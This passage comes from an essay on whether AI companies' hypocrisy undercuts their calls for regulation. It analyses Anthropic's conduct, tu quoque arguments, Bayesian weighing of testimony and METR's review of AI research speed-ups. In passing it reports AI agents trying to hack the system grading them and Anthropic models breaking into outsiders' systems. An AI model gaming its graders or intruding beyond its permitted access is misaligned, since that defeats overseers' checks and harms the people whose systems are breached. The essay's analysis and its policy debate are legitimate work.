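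The public interest also differs between the two cases. The Court thought the clean hands doctrine was especially important in a patent case, because turning away a dishonest plaintiff also protects the public from a monopoly based on fraud. But if an AI safety law is good, the public loses when the legislature rejects it because of who proposed it. The hypocritical company would suffer little, since it could keep racing.

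Demanding a law for everyone therefore resembles the railroads' petition more than Automotive's lawsuit, but the resemblance has limits. Black was interpreting the Sherman Act, an antitrust law, with the constitutional right to petition in mind. He called the deception in the campaigns reprehensible and held only that the Act did not forbid it. His opinion gives a senator no reason to trust a company that misleads her. The doctrine also protects people who ask for a monopoly or an exemption, so it doesn't help her judge which requests are fair.

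The clean hands doctrine is a better guide when a company asks the government for a benefit for itself. Suppose Anthropic asked officials to block a rival's model under rules that exempted Anthropic. The government would be using its power for one company against another, much as a court does for a plaintiff, and the rival could fairly object that Anthropic builds the same thing. But it would be a mistake to treat the doctrine as a settled principle that wrongdoers may not ask for help. Judges have wide discretion about when to apply it, and Anenson notes that legal writers have largely ignored or disparaged it, even though courts approve of it.

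### Accusing people of hypocrisy in politics

Even if a politician or a company is hypocritical, saying so may do little good. In *Hypocrisy in Politics*, O'Brien and Whelan (2022) argue that accusations of hypocrisy in politics are worse than the hypocrisy itself. One of their examples is Scotland's chief medical officer, who told people to stay at home during the pandemic and then travelled to her second home. Her trip deserved criticism, but it could not show whether the lockdown was a good policy.

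O'Brien and Whelan think people often treat an accusation of hypocrisy as if it settled the argument. When students at Oxford campaigned to remove a statue of Cecil Rhodes, critics pointed out that one campaigner was there on a Rhodes scholarship, and some seemed to conclude that the statue should therefore stay. The accusation is also vague, because people use the same word for lying, self-deception, double standards and weakness of will, which are not equally bad. O'Brien and Whelan would rather critics identified and criticised the actual fault.

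Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic support this advice, because they were specific enough for Amodei to concede some of them. The word "phony" probably would not have led to a similar concession.

O'Brien and Whelan also point out that the easiest way to stop being a hypocrite is to stop preaching. Many democracies preach human rights and fall short of them. If they gave up preaching, nobody could accuse them of hypocrisy, but things would be worse. An AI company could make itself consistent in the same way, by withdrawing its calls for regulation and continuing to race.

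O'Brien and Whelan's most useful example is a politician who campaigns to abolish private schools and sends her own child to one. They accept that she should perhaps not condemn other parents for doing the same. But they don't think she loses the standing to argue against private schools, or that she owes voters an explanation. Her child might have severe disabilities that only this school can cater for, and she would have to reveal this to satisfy her critics. O'Brien and Whelan think such demands for candour are especially hard on women, whose private choices often meet with hostility. A woman who campaigns to make abortion more acceptable should not have to say whether she has had one.

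Not all of this applies to companies. A company may have trade secrets or security reasons for saying little, but it has no child to protect, and it can usually admit that it is racing without revealing anything confidential. A company with lobbyists and a large market value is also hard to silence. Legislators can therefore ask Anthropic for more candour than O'Brien and Whelan would ask of the politician. But their main point applies equally to Anthropic, which can argue for limits on racing while it races, just as the politician can argue for closing private schools while she uses one.

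Yaure has a higher opinion of challenges to standing and thinks they can start a conversation that helps both sides understand the wrong better. If Anthropic reproached OpenAI for racing and OpenAI replied "you race too", Anthropic would have to explain when racing is acceptable. A legislator would learn something from the explanation. O'Brien and Whelan can accept this, since they object to accusations that end the conversation.

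### When a proposal sounds like a reproach

It is difficult in practice for a hypocritical company to avoid trouble by keeping its proposals free of blame. O'Brien and Whelan concede that people hear blame in a speaker's tone and expression as well as in the words, and easily mistake advice for blame. Tognazzini once told his partner about the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that we ought to give away much of our money. She asked how much Singer gives away. Tognazzini told her this was a fallacy, but later decided that they were both right, because she had heard a reproach where he heard only an argument, and her question was a reasonable reply to a reproach.

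Amodei's rivals could hear his proposals in the same way. When a company asks the government to require every AI company to admit outside evaluators, and mentions that it already does, it implies that the others are falling short. When its chief executive calls a certain way of building AI reckless, he is also criticizing the companies that build it that way.

Isserow and Klein note that a speaker can soften this effect by saying "I'm not in a position to criticize him, but" before giving an opinion. Amodei did something similar when he admitted that incidents like OpenAI's had happened at Anthropic. But a preface can't remove all the blame from a speech, and listeners may suspect the speaker added it only to make the blame easier to deliver.

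In other work, Piovarchy argues that a hypocritical pronouncement is objectionable even if it blames nobody. People sustain valuable norms partly by signalling their commitment to them, and everyone has an interest in knowing which signals are true. If a company calls for restraint without meaning it, others may rely on a commitment that doesn't exist. This complaint is stronger than complaints based on blame, because the company can't answer it by pointing out that it only proposed a law.

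A senator who suspects that Anthropic's signals are false has good reason not to rely on voluntary promises. But her suspicion is still a complaint about the company, and it is no argument against a law with inspections and penalties, which would let her check the company's conduct without relying on what it says about itself.

When a speech both proposes something and blames someone, listeners can respond to the proposal and the blame separately. If Anthropic says OpenAI should be ashamed of racing, OpenAI may ignore it because Anthropic is racing too. That reply is less useful to Congress, which doesn't build AI models and isn't being blamed for racing. Congress would have its own reply if a company blamed it for failing to pass laws that the company's lobbyists had opposed.

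### Asking for rules and writing them

A company that calls for regulation may also expect to help decide what the regulation will be. Karpf worries about this when he asks who should set the pace. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. Karpf expects that without such a requirement, the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

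Karpf also cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who pointed out that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Regulation therefore does not have to start from the industry's proposals.

None of this depends on hypocrisy. A company that stopped training new models years ago and now lives off the ones it has could condemn racing without being hypocritical. But it would still favour rules that suited its old models, so nobody should let it write the law alone. Similarly, the council shouldn't let Martin draw the parking map even if he sells his car and takes up cycling, because he might put all the spaces outside other people's houses.

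A further reason comes from Darwall, who argues that anyone who claims authority over others must be able to justify it to them in a way that respects their equal standing. An elected legislature can at least try to do this. A company's expertise is a good reason to listen to it, but its competitors and the public never agreed to obey it. Even a company with a spotless record lacks the authority to write the rules.

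Asking for a law and writing it can overlap. Anyone may send a legislator a draft, and a specific draft is often more useful than a vague appeal. But busy staff may copy a definition or a threshold without noticing whom it favours, and the leaked bill would have let a company choose its own evaluator. Legislators can reduce this risk by also asking the company's rivals and critics for drafts, and by making the final choices themselves. Black's remark that interested people supply much of the government's information is a reason to hear what they know, but not to let them decide.

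Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants us to trust the industry to regulate itself. The accusation better fits the second step of Amodei's September plan, in which the companies would agree on limits among themselves. They would then set the pace for everybody, including people who had no part in the agreement. A legislature that liked the idea could set the limits itself and call the companies as witnesses.

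## Judging the case for regulation on its merits

Before a legislature sets limits on AI development, it has to decide whether limits are a good idea. The answer doesn't depend on whether a company has the right to ask for them. The company's conduct can bear on its argument only indirectly, so most logic textbooks are nearly right to treat it as irrelevant. Some of the people who call Amodei a hypocrite may have such an indirect connection in mind.

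### The textbook fallacy

Aikin sets out the textbook tu quoque roughly as follows:

1. A speaker recommends a plan and gives a reason for it.
2. The speaker does not follow the plan.
3. So the reason is false, or the plan is not worth following.

Suppose Ruth's neighbour Martin wants the council to ban parking on their narrow street, and she rejects his argument because he parks there himself. His parking there doesn't change how narrow the street is. *Tu Quoque?* identifies two mistakes in her reasoning. She treats a fact about Martin as if it settled whether what he said is true. She also infers what people ought to do from what one man does, and Martin can answer that he ought to stop too.

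Exposing the fallacy does not support Martin's proposal, however. In an example from the same paper, someone claims that lying is always wrong, and a listener objects that the speaker once lied to a killer who demanded at gunpoint to know where his victim was. The listener is right to reject the rule, but not because the speaker broke it. Likewise, a critic who calls Amodei a phony may be right that his rules are bad, but needs a reason other than hypocrisy.

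"You too" is a good reply to a complaint when one party's duty depends on the other's. For example, a seller who never delivered the goods can't complain that the buyer hasn't paid. OpenAI could give Anthropic this reply only if Anthropic had broken a pact between the two companies to slow down. Duties under a statute wouldn't depend on whether others comply, just as drivers must keep to the speed limit even when other drivers don't.

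### When conduct does bear on the argument

Aikin thinks we can often read a charge of hypocrisy as an attack on the speaker's authority:

1. The speaker recommends a plan for certain circumstances.
2. The speaker regularly fails to follow it in those circumstances.
3. Someone who regularly fails to follow a plan does not really believe in it.
4. Only a sincere speaker is an authority.
5. So the speaker is not an authority on the plan.

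Step 3 is the weak step, because people fail to follow plans they believe in. In *Attacking authority*, Matthews mentions the actor Yul Brynner, who died of lung cancer in 1985 and left behind a commercial urging people not to smoke. Matthews thinks losing self-control can give an addict more authority on the subject. A company can't blame addiction for failing to follow its own plan, but it may have another explanation, as the passenger in the train robbery does.

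On Matthews's account, even a successful charge of inconsistency shows only that we can't accept a claim just because this person makes it. Matthews describes an Australian television interview in which a marketing executive explained at length how effectively advertising changes behaviour, then denied that it had any real link to the rise in teenage smoking. Viewers could reasonably stop taking his word for it, but they still didn't know whether advertising makes teenagers smoke. Similarly, Karpf's remark that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the share sale could lead readers to stop taking Amodei's word, but it gives them no reason to doubt anything in his essay that they can check for themselves.

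Aikin adds that a speaker can lose authority through failures in a related area, like a father who drinks too much and lectures his son about cigarettes. Anthropic's models have broken into outsiders' systems, which gives critics a reason to doubt the company's advice on how to make AI safe. It is not a reason to doubt the company's warnings that AI is dangerous, because the break-ins are evidence of that danger.

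A legislator might decide to ignore the speaker and judge only the argument. Aikin warns that this is harder than it sounds, because bad arguments can easily pass for good ones among people who don't know the field. His warning amounts to another argument from conduct:

1. The speaker gives what looks like a good argument for a plan.
2. The speaker regularly fails to follow the plan.
3. So the speaker is probably insincere or incompetent on the subject.
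4. Insincere or incompetent speakers tend to pick convenient evidence and skip the standard objections.
5. So the argument is probably worse than it looks.

Step 3 is again the weak one, for the same reason as before. But a legislator can take the warning seriously without being sure of that step, because she can ask someone independent to look for the missing evidence. Once that person has looked, she can learn nothing more about the argument from the speaker's conduct.

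She should also consider which evidence is likely to be missing. A company that keeps building AI has at least as strong a motive to play down the danger as to exaggerate it, though critics usually suspect exaggeration. In November, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Any evidence Amodei has left out may well show that his own proposals are too mild.

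Aikin's remaining form is about the plan itself. He quotes Peter Schweizer, a conservative critic, who asked how liberals' prescriptions could work for the rest of us if they don't work for the liberals. In a shortened version, the argument runs:

1. The speaker recommends a plan and has the means to follow it.
2. The speaker's circumstances are similar to those the plan is meant for.
3. The speaker regularly fails to follow it.
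4. If people with the means and the right circumstances don't follow their own plan, the plan is impracticable.
5. So nobody should adopt it.

This reasoning works quite well for diets. If a diet book writer has a private chef and every reason to stay thin but still can't keep to the diet, his readers probably won't manage it either. Even then, step 4 is too strong, since he may simply prefer other food.

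When someone uses this argument against limits on AI, the weak point is step 2. The plan is for all the companies to slow down together, so a company that won't slow down alone has not tried it. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* mocks this confusion in a dialogue where one speaker proposes that China and the United States both pause, and the other keeps objecting that China will race ahead while America pauses alone. The supporter grants that some real worries do apply to a joint pause, since China might refuse to agree, or agree and then cheat.

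Amodei also recommends some measures that a company can take alone, and Anthropic's conduct counts in favour of these. It has begun working with embedded evaluators and has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If it sustains both practices without serious trouble, legislators will have some evidence that other companies could do the same.

### Tu quoque judo

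In tu quoque judo, the speaker turns the charge of hypocrisy into evidence for his case, as Aikin does with Gore's flying. A father who smokes can do the same if he has warned his son that cigarettes are addictive, because his failure to quit is evidence that they are.

Set out in steps, an AI company's version is:

1. The company says that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone.
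2. The company wants to slow down and has ample means to do so.
3. It does not slow down.
4. So competition is probably as powerful as the company says, and only a common rule will work.

This excuse can seem too easy. A trawler owner might call for catch limits while filling his nets every day. He could say his full nets prove that the fleet needs limits, because other boats will take any fish he leaves. But an owner who loves money and hopes the limits never come could say the same thing, and an observer couldn't tell the two apart by how they fish. If a company can cite its racing as proof that we need a law, and any restraint as proof of its sincerity, nothing it does can count against it.

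The excuse is sometimes true, though, and the trawler owner could support it with evidence besides his full nets. He would have to prefer a smaller catch if every other boat also took less, and other boats would have to catch the fish he left. He would also need to have taken the steps that don't depend on the other boats, such as using a net that lets young fish escape. And the limits would have to be ones that the other boats would obey.

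Anthropic only partly passes these tests. Amodei wants to go more slowly, but in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wouldn't choose to pause anyway, so he can't cite Anthropic's failure to pause as evidence of how strong the competition is. Judo can excuse only the company's failure to go more slowly.

People who worry about AI disagree about whether other companies would do the work anyway if Anthropic held back. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) opposes the view that careful companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. If the race can't be stopped, Alexander wants these companies to stay in it and get as far ahead as possible. They could then pause together near the end and use their lead, perhaps only two or six months, for safety research with very advanced models.

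Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its capability research, move the staff to safety work and products, and start again if nobody followed. It would give up much less than by dropping out for good, and would get some idea of how its rivals would respond. A company that has never tried this can't say that competition made it impossible.

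Amodei has weakened the excuse. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and that his race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, when Anthropic slows down, the field slows somewhat too, and Anthropic keeps part of its influence.

Anthropic has also started taking some steps that don't depend on its rivals, though they are small so far. It delayed training its next model by six weeks, but research continued during the delay. Lifland's group estimates that this will hold back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. The group expects more from the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress. These steps don't show how much more the company could have done alone,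 because Anthropic chose their size.

### Lumer's objection

Christoph Lumer, a philosopher at the University of Siena, doubts that any argument of this kind is good. He was commenting on *Tu quoque arguments, subjunctive inconsistency, and questions of relevance* (Anderson, Aikin and colleagues, 2011), which argues that a charge about what a speaker would think in another situation is relevant if that situation would improve the speaker's judgement. It is fair to tell a supporter of the Tennessee Titans, an American football team, that he would see how dirtily they play if he weren't a fan, but not to tell an opponent of the death penalty that she would change her mind if someone murdered her child, because grief would distort her judgement of what punishment is proportionate.

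Lumer accepts that someone who points out an inconsistency can legitimately ask the speaker to withdraw one of the conflicting claims or, if the conflict is with something he has already done, at least to explain it. But Lumer thinks it is a mistake to treat this request as an argument for a conclusion. The intended conclusion is usually unclear, and the inconsistency doesn't support one conclusion over another. If two claims conflict, at least one must be false, but we can't tell which from the conflict alone.

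This describes the dispute over Anthropic fairly well. Sacks and Soares both see a mismatch between the company's warnings and its behaviour. Sacks thinks the warnings are becoming a panic, and Soares thinks the behaviour is inexcusable. Both could be wrong if the danger is real but Anthropic is right that taking part makes everyone safer. The mismatch gives Amodei something to explain, but a legislator can't infer from it whether to vote for a law.

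Lumer also considers how someone might repair the argument from impracticability, which needs a general premise, such as that a proposal is unreasonable if even its defenders don't follow it. He replies that this premise is false for nearly every proposal, because people are fallible and a principle can be good even if nobody always follows it. A defender's failure to follow a proposal can at most prompt us to look for a problem with it.

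Anderson and colleagues answer that some of these arguments do have a clear conclusion. If someone says that Odysseus never gets home in the *Odyssey*, we can tell him that he would say otherwise if he read to the end. That reply is good only because we already know that people who have finished a book are better placed to say how it ends. It is much harder to say who is well placed to judge an AI company's proposals. If Amodei left Anthropic and sold his shares, he would have less reason to favour the company, but in time he would also know less about its models.

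### The argument in four premises

Without the names of the people who make it, the argument for binding limits on AI looks like this:

1. Unrestrained progress in AI carries a grave risk.
2. One company's restraint would not stop the others.
3. Binding rules could restrain them all.
4. The benefits of such rules would exceed their costs.

So governments should adopt binding rules. Anyone who rejects this conclusion should be able to say which premise is false or doubtful, and calling Amodei a hypocrite does not address any of the premises.

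The public can check part of the case for a grave risk, because METR published an investigation of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agents tried to hack the system that was grading them, but no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incident shows that AI agents can behave this way, but it doesn't show that they can already cause a catastrophe. For the rest of the case, Amodei relies on his forecast that a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast depends partly on how fast AI is improving inside the companies, where outsiders can see much less.

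Anthropic's racing is weak evidence against this premise. We might expect a company that foresaw a catastrophe to stop, but Anthropic believes that it reduces the danger by taking part. How much to discount the company's word matters only for the parts of the case that nobody else can check. The race may also add to the risk. A legislator who believes that companies in a hurry take less care has a reason to worry about AI even if she ignores everything they say about it.

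The claim that one company's restraint would not stop the others is harder to check. Rivals' models and spending are mostly public, but until Anthropic holds back, we can only guess how they would respond. Anthropic's own racing is little evidence of this, because it shows only what Anthropic does while the others race. At most, we can infer that if a company founded on caution won't hold back, less cautious companies probably won't either.

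Anthropic's racing may even count slightly against the premise. Mowshowitz argues that it induces others to race, and if he is right, they would probably slow down a little if Anthropic did. But they could slow down without stopping, and one capable rival would be enough to keep the race going. The best evidence for the premise is therefore how rivals behave. Musk, for instance, agreed with Amodei in September but did not promise anything.

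Whether binding rules could restrain every company depends mostly on how governments write and enforce them, and experts can examine that without taking any company's word. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that no one yet knows what pacing AI development would mean or how it would work. Without that detail, opponents attack policies that supporters don't want, and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

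Amodei's November essay offered some of the missing detail, including a proposed waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks it is much too weak on its own. Lifland also doubts that American rules could slow AI development for long enough without an international agreement, because the American lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that may be necessary. These are serious doubts about the premise, and whether Anthropic races is not evidence for or against them.

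The claim that regulation's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks is partly a judgement about values, so no company's assurance can settle it. Amodei's own hopes for AI make the drawbacks look serious. He believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, a law that delayed those cures by a year would lead to many deaths. He also believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. Both forecasts come from someone whose company sells AI, and a legislator has to weigh one against the other.

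Anthropic's racing isn't evidence for or against this premise either. It shows that building AI is worth a great deal to Anthropic, but the company collects the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. Similarly, we can't tell from the trawler owner's full nets whether the town would be better off with catch limits.

The drawbacks of regulation also depend on what else is in the bill. A federal law that cancelled stronger state laws, or protected companies from lawsuits, might leave the public less safe. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying in November that a federal law should primarily set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. A legislator can compare the texts and see that these terms are better for the public than those in the draft bill that leaked in October.

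### The same argument from people who build nothing

A critic might say that Amodei would take a different position on regulation if he didn't run an AI company. We can partly test this by listening to people who don't run one.

Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and does not build AI models. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators, and agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Lifland thinks this power would have "many huge problems" but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Lifland also goes much further than Amodei, arguing that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that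 failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

All four premises are there, and the proposed limits are stricter. But Sacks's advice that worried companies should slow down doesn't work as a reply to Lifland, who has no models to stop training. An opponent would have to argue that the danger is smaller than Lifland thinks, that China would never agree, or that a pause would mean giving up too much.

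Karpf is a useful second example because he distrusts Amodei and has spent years criticizing technology executives' manifestos. He still agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, and he thinks a contest for customers and investors' money, with almost no rules, is likely to end very badly. He also argues that regulation can change this by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. His argument supports binding rules without relying on Amodei's claims about swarms of agents, although he doesn't endorse Amodei's version of those rules.

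Agreement from outsiders is less valuable when they get their facts from the companies. If a forecaster learns from Anthropic how fast its models are improving, her forecast is not independent evidence of that speed. So a legislator who has listened carefully to outsiders may still have to decide how far to believe the companies.

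## Deciding how far to discount the company's word

Anthropic's model Mythos Preview seemed to represent more than eight months of progress made in two, which raised the question of whether earlier AI models had helped build it. Anthropic said the gains came from human research and that it had interviewed the researchers to check. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, quotes the company's admission that this was its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details would reveal its research.

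Parts of the case for limits on AI rest on facts that a legislator can't check for herself. Aikin's argument from insincerity may give her a reason to discount what a hypocritical company tells her, but it doesn't determine by how much.

### The arithmetic of a doubtful witness

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 40%, for example, is the same as odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. The rule is:

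odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A dog that barks at burglars and at almost nothing else has a high ratio, so its barking is strong evidence of a burglar. A dog that barks just as often when nobody is there has a ratio of 1, so its barking should neither raise nor lower its owner's estimate of the chance of a burglar.

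In an invented example, a senator thinks there is a 40% chance that binding limits on AI are necessary, and a company tells her that they are. If the company is sincere, it says this with probability 0.8 when limits are necessary and 0.2 when they aren't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so her odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3, a probability of about 73%. If the company is insincere, it says the same thing with probability 0.6 either way, because the statement suits it. The ratio is then 1, so she stays at 40%.

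Usually she won't know which kind of company she is listening to. If she thinks insincerity as likely as not, she averages the two. The company then asks for limits with probability 0.7 if they are necessary and 0.4 if they aren't, a ratio of 1.75, and she ends at about 54%. Other degrees of suspicion give other results:

| Chance that the company is insincere | Asks for limits if they are necessary | Asks for limits if they are not | Likelihood ratio | Senator ends at |
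|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 73% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.75 | 54% |
| 75% | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.3 | 46% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 40% |

The request should also make her slightly more suspicious of the company. Starting from 40%, she would expect a sincere company to ask for limits 44% of the time and an insincere one 60% of the time. Hearing the request therefore lowers her estimate of the chance that this company is sincere from 50% to about 42%, even though it makes her more confident that limits are necessary.

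Even if she becomes certain that the company is insincere, her estimate only returns to 40%, where it was before the company spoke. A critic who concludes that there is nothing to worry about because Amodei doesn't mean what he says is treating worthless testimony as evidence of safety. Besides, 40% may be enough to act on, just as nobody should drive a bus over a bridge that an engineer thinks has a 40% chance of being unsafe.

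An insincere request is evidence against limits only if the company is more likely to ask for them when they are unnecessary than when they are necessary. A company that knew its models were harmless might call for strict tests because it was sure to pass them and would look responsible, while a company that knew its models were dangerous might keep quiet for fear of a ban. If such a company asked with probability 0.3 when limits were necessary and 0.6 when they weren't, its request should lower the senator's estimate that limits are necessary to 25%. But she would need a reason to think the company behaves this way, and the fact that it races while asking for limits doesn't give her one.

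A sincere company can also be a poor witness. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 hold only if the sincere company can tell whether limits are necessary. A company full of anxious people might ask for limits with probability 0.9 if limits were necessary and 0.8 if they weren't. Its request would be sincere, but it should raise the senator's estimate only from 40% to 43%.

### Gain, cost and consistency

To improve on a guess of 50%, the senator can start with what the company would gain from the rule. A fire extinguisher salesman may honestly believe that your kitchen is a fire hazard, but he would probably tell you so in any case. The more a company would gain from a rule whether or not the public needs it, the closer the ratio for its request is to 1.

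Established companies often gain from regulation. A test that costs every developer the same amount is a smaller burden for the one with the most customers, and a company that already runs the test pays little extra. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the industry they were meant to control. The tests he proposes would at least spare small developers, because they would apply only above a threshold of computing power.

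It is harder to say who would gain from a limit on speed. The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would do the most harm to the company whose AI is improving fastest, but it might also make that company harder to overtake. Unless the senator knows which effect is larger, she can't assume the proposal is either self-serving or a sacrifice.

A warning can also hurt the company that gives it by frightening customers, giving plaintiffs something to quote in court and attracting investigators. Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, for example, was politically dangerous, as Amodei recalls in a reply to Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reproduces. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals could have looked for a safer way.

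Some warnings do much less harm than others to the company that gives them, though. If a chief executive says that AI may soon be able to take over the internet, investors also hear that the product works, but nobody is likely to see Anthropic's admission that Claude broke into outsiders' systems as an advertisement. Suppose, again with invented figures, that sincere companies make such a damaging admission half the time and insincere ones a tenth of the time. The admission should then raise the senator's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 83%, and the company's call for limits would take her to about 66% instead of 54%. The admission counts for less if a journalist was about to publish the story anyway. Acts of restraint that hurt the company's business can also raise her confidence in its sincerity, although Amodei himself remarks that people could find an ulterior motive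 for each of Anthropic's.

Consistency matters mainly when a company's interests have changed. A company that asked for rules when it was behind and still asks for them when it is ahead is more likely to mean it. Amodei cites his July 2023 testimony to the US Senate as an early example of Anthropic's support for regulation, and the rules the company asks for have become stricter since then. Its own commitments have a more mixed history, since it let in outside evaluators but dropped its promise to stop even if others did not. Changes in a company's position are suspicious only when they repeatedly suit its interests.

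The senator should also compare a company's public statements with its private ones, if she can learn of them. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was not false, but it gave readers a less worrying picture than the company had.

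An earlier risk report had a similar fault. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the company's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one.

Both times, Anthropic reassured its readers more than its evidence justified. A company may have a motive to be alarming about AI in general and reassuring about its own models, so the senator shouldn't discount everything it says equally. On this record, she should be most careful with the reassurances.

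### What METR could confirm

She can also look for someone who has seen the evidence and doesn't work for the company. The best example so far is METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

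Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This supports the first of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

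In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average, but Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This makes it harder to suspect the team of finding acceleration because they were looking for it.

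But the assessment confirms only the pace of progress, not the danger. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can check much less of this than they might like. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. The public can see mainly scores on an index of benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, these scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other ways of analysing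 them give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider has to rely on METR's judgment, so the senator now has to ask how far to trust METR, as well as Anthropic.

Much of what she finds is encouraging. METR took no payment for the work, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units companies use to meter AI use). One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic, declined it, and had a colleague without that conflict review the work. METR also criticised redactions after pointing out that it might lose access to companies by doing so. That criticism and its unflattering reviews of the risk reports are good evidence that METR doesn't approve of whatever Anthropic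 does.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is still far too close to Anthropic. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works from a research centre that also houses staff from AI labs. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only as much authority over Anthropic as Anthropic chooses to give it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, but METR can't evaluate Anthropic unless Anthropic gives it access.

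One incident supports Gyges. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Of everything METR set out to examine, this bore most directly on the charge of hypocrisy. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to the risks of AI. A confirmed figure would have helped the senator judge that claim, and without one she should give the claim little weight for now.

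The redactions are weaker evidence about the company's sincerity. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers go faster. A company would want to keep such information from its rivals whether it sincerely feared the race or cared only about beating them.

A British parliamentary committee has since tested this explanation. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious. In a reply of the same date and title, Byrne (2026) cited both statements as reasons why Parliament had to see the evidence, so Anthropic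 might have faced less pressure if it had called the findings trivial. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's explanation is a good reason not to publish the material, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that promises confidentiality, unless the company expects a leak. If Anthropic refuses again, the senator may reasonably suspect that it has other reasons. Unlike ordinary readers, she also has a way to compel disclosure. Mowshowitz, following the journalist Kelsey Piper, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators who can read the evidence have much less need to estimate anyone's sincerity.

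### The critics' interests

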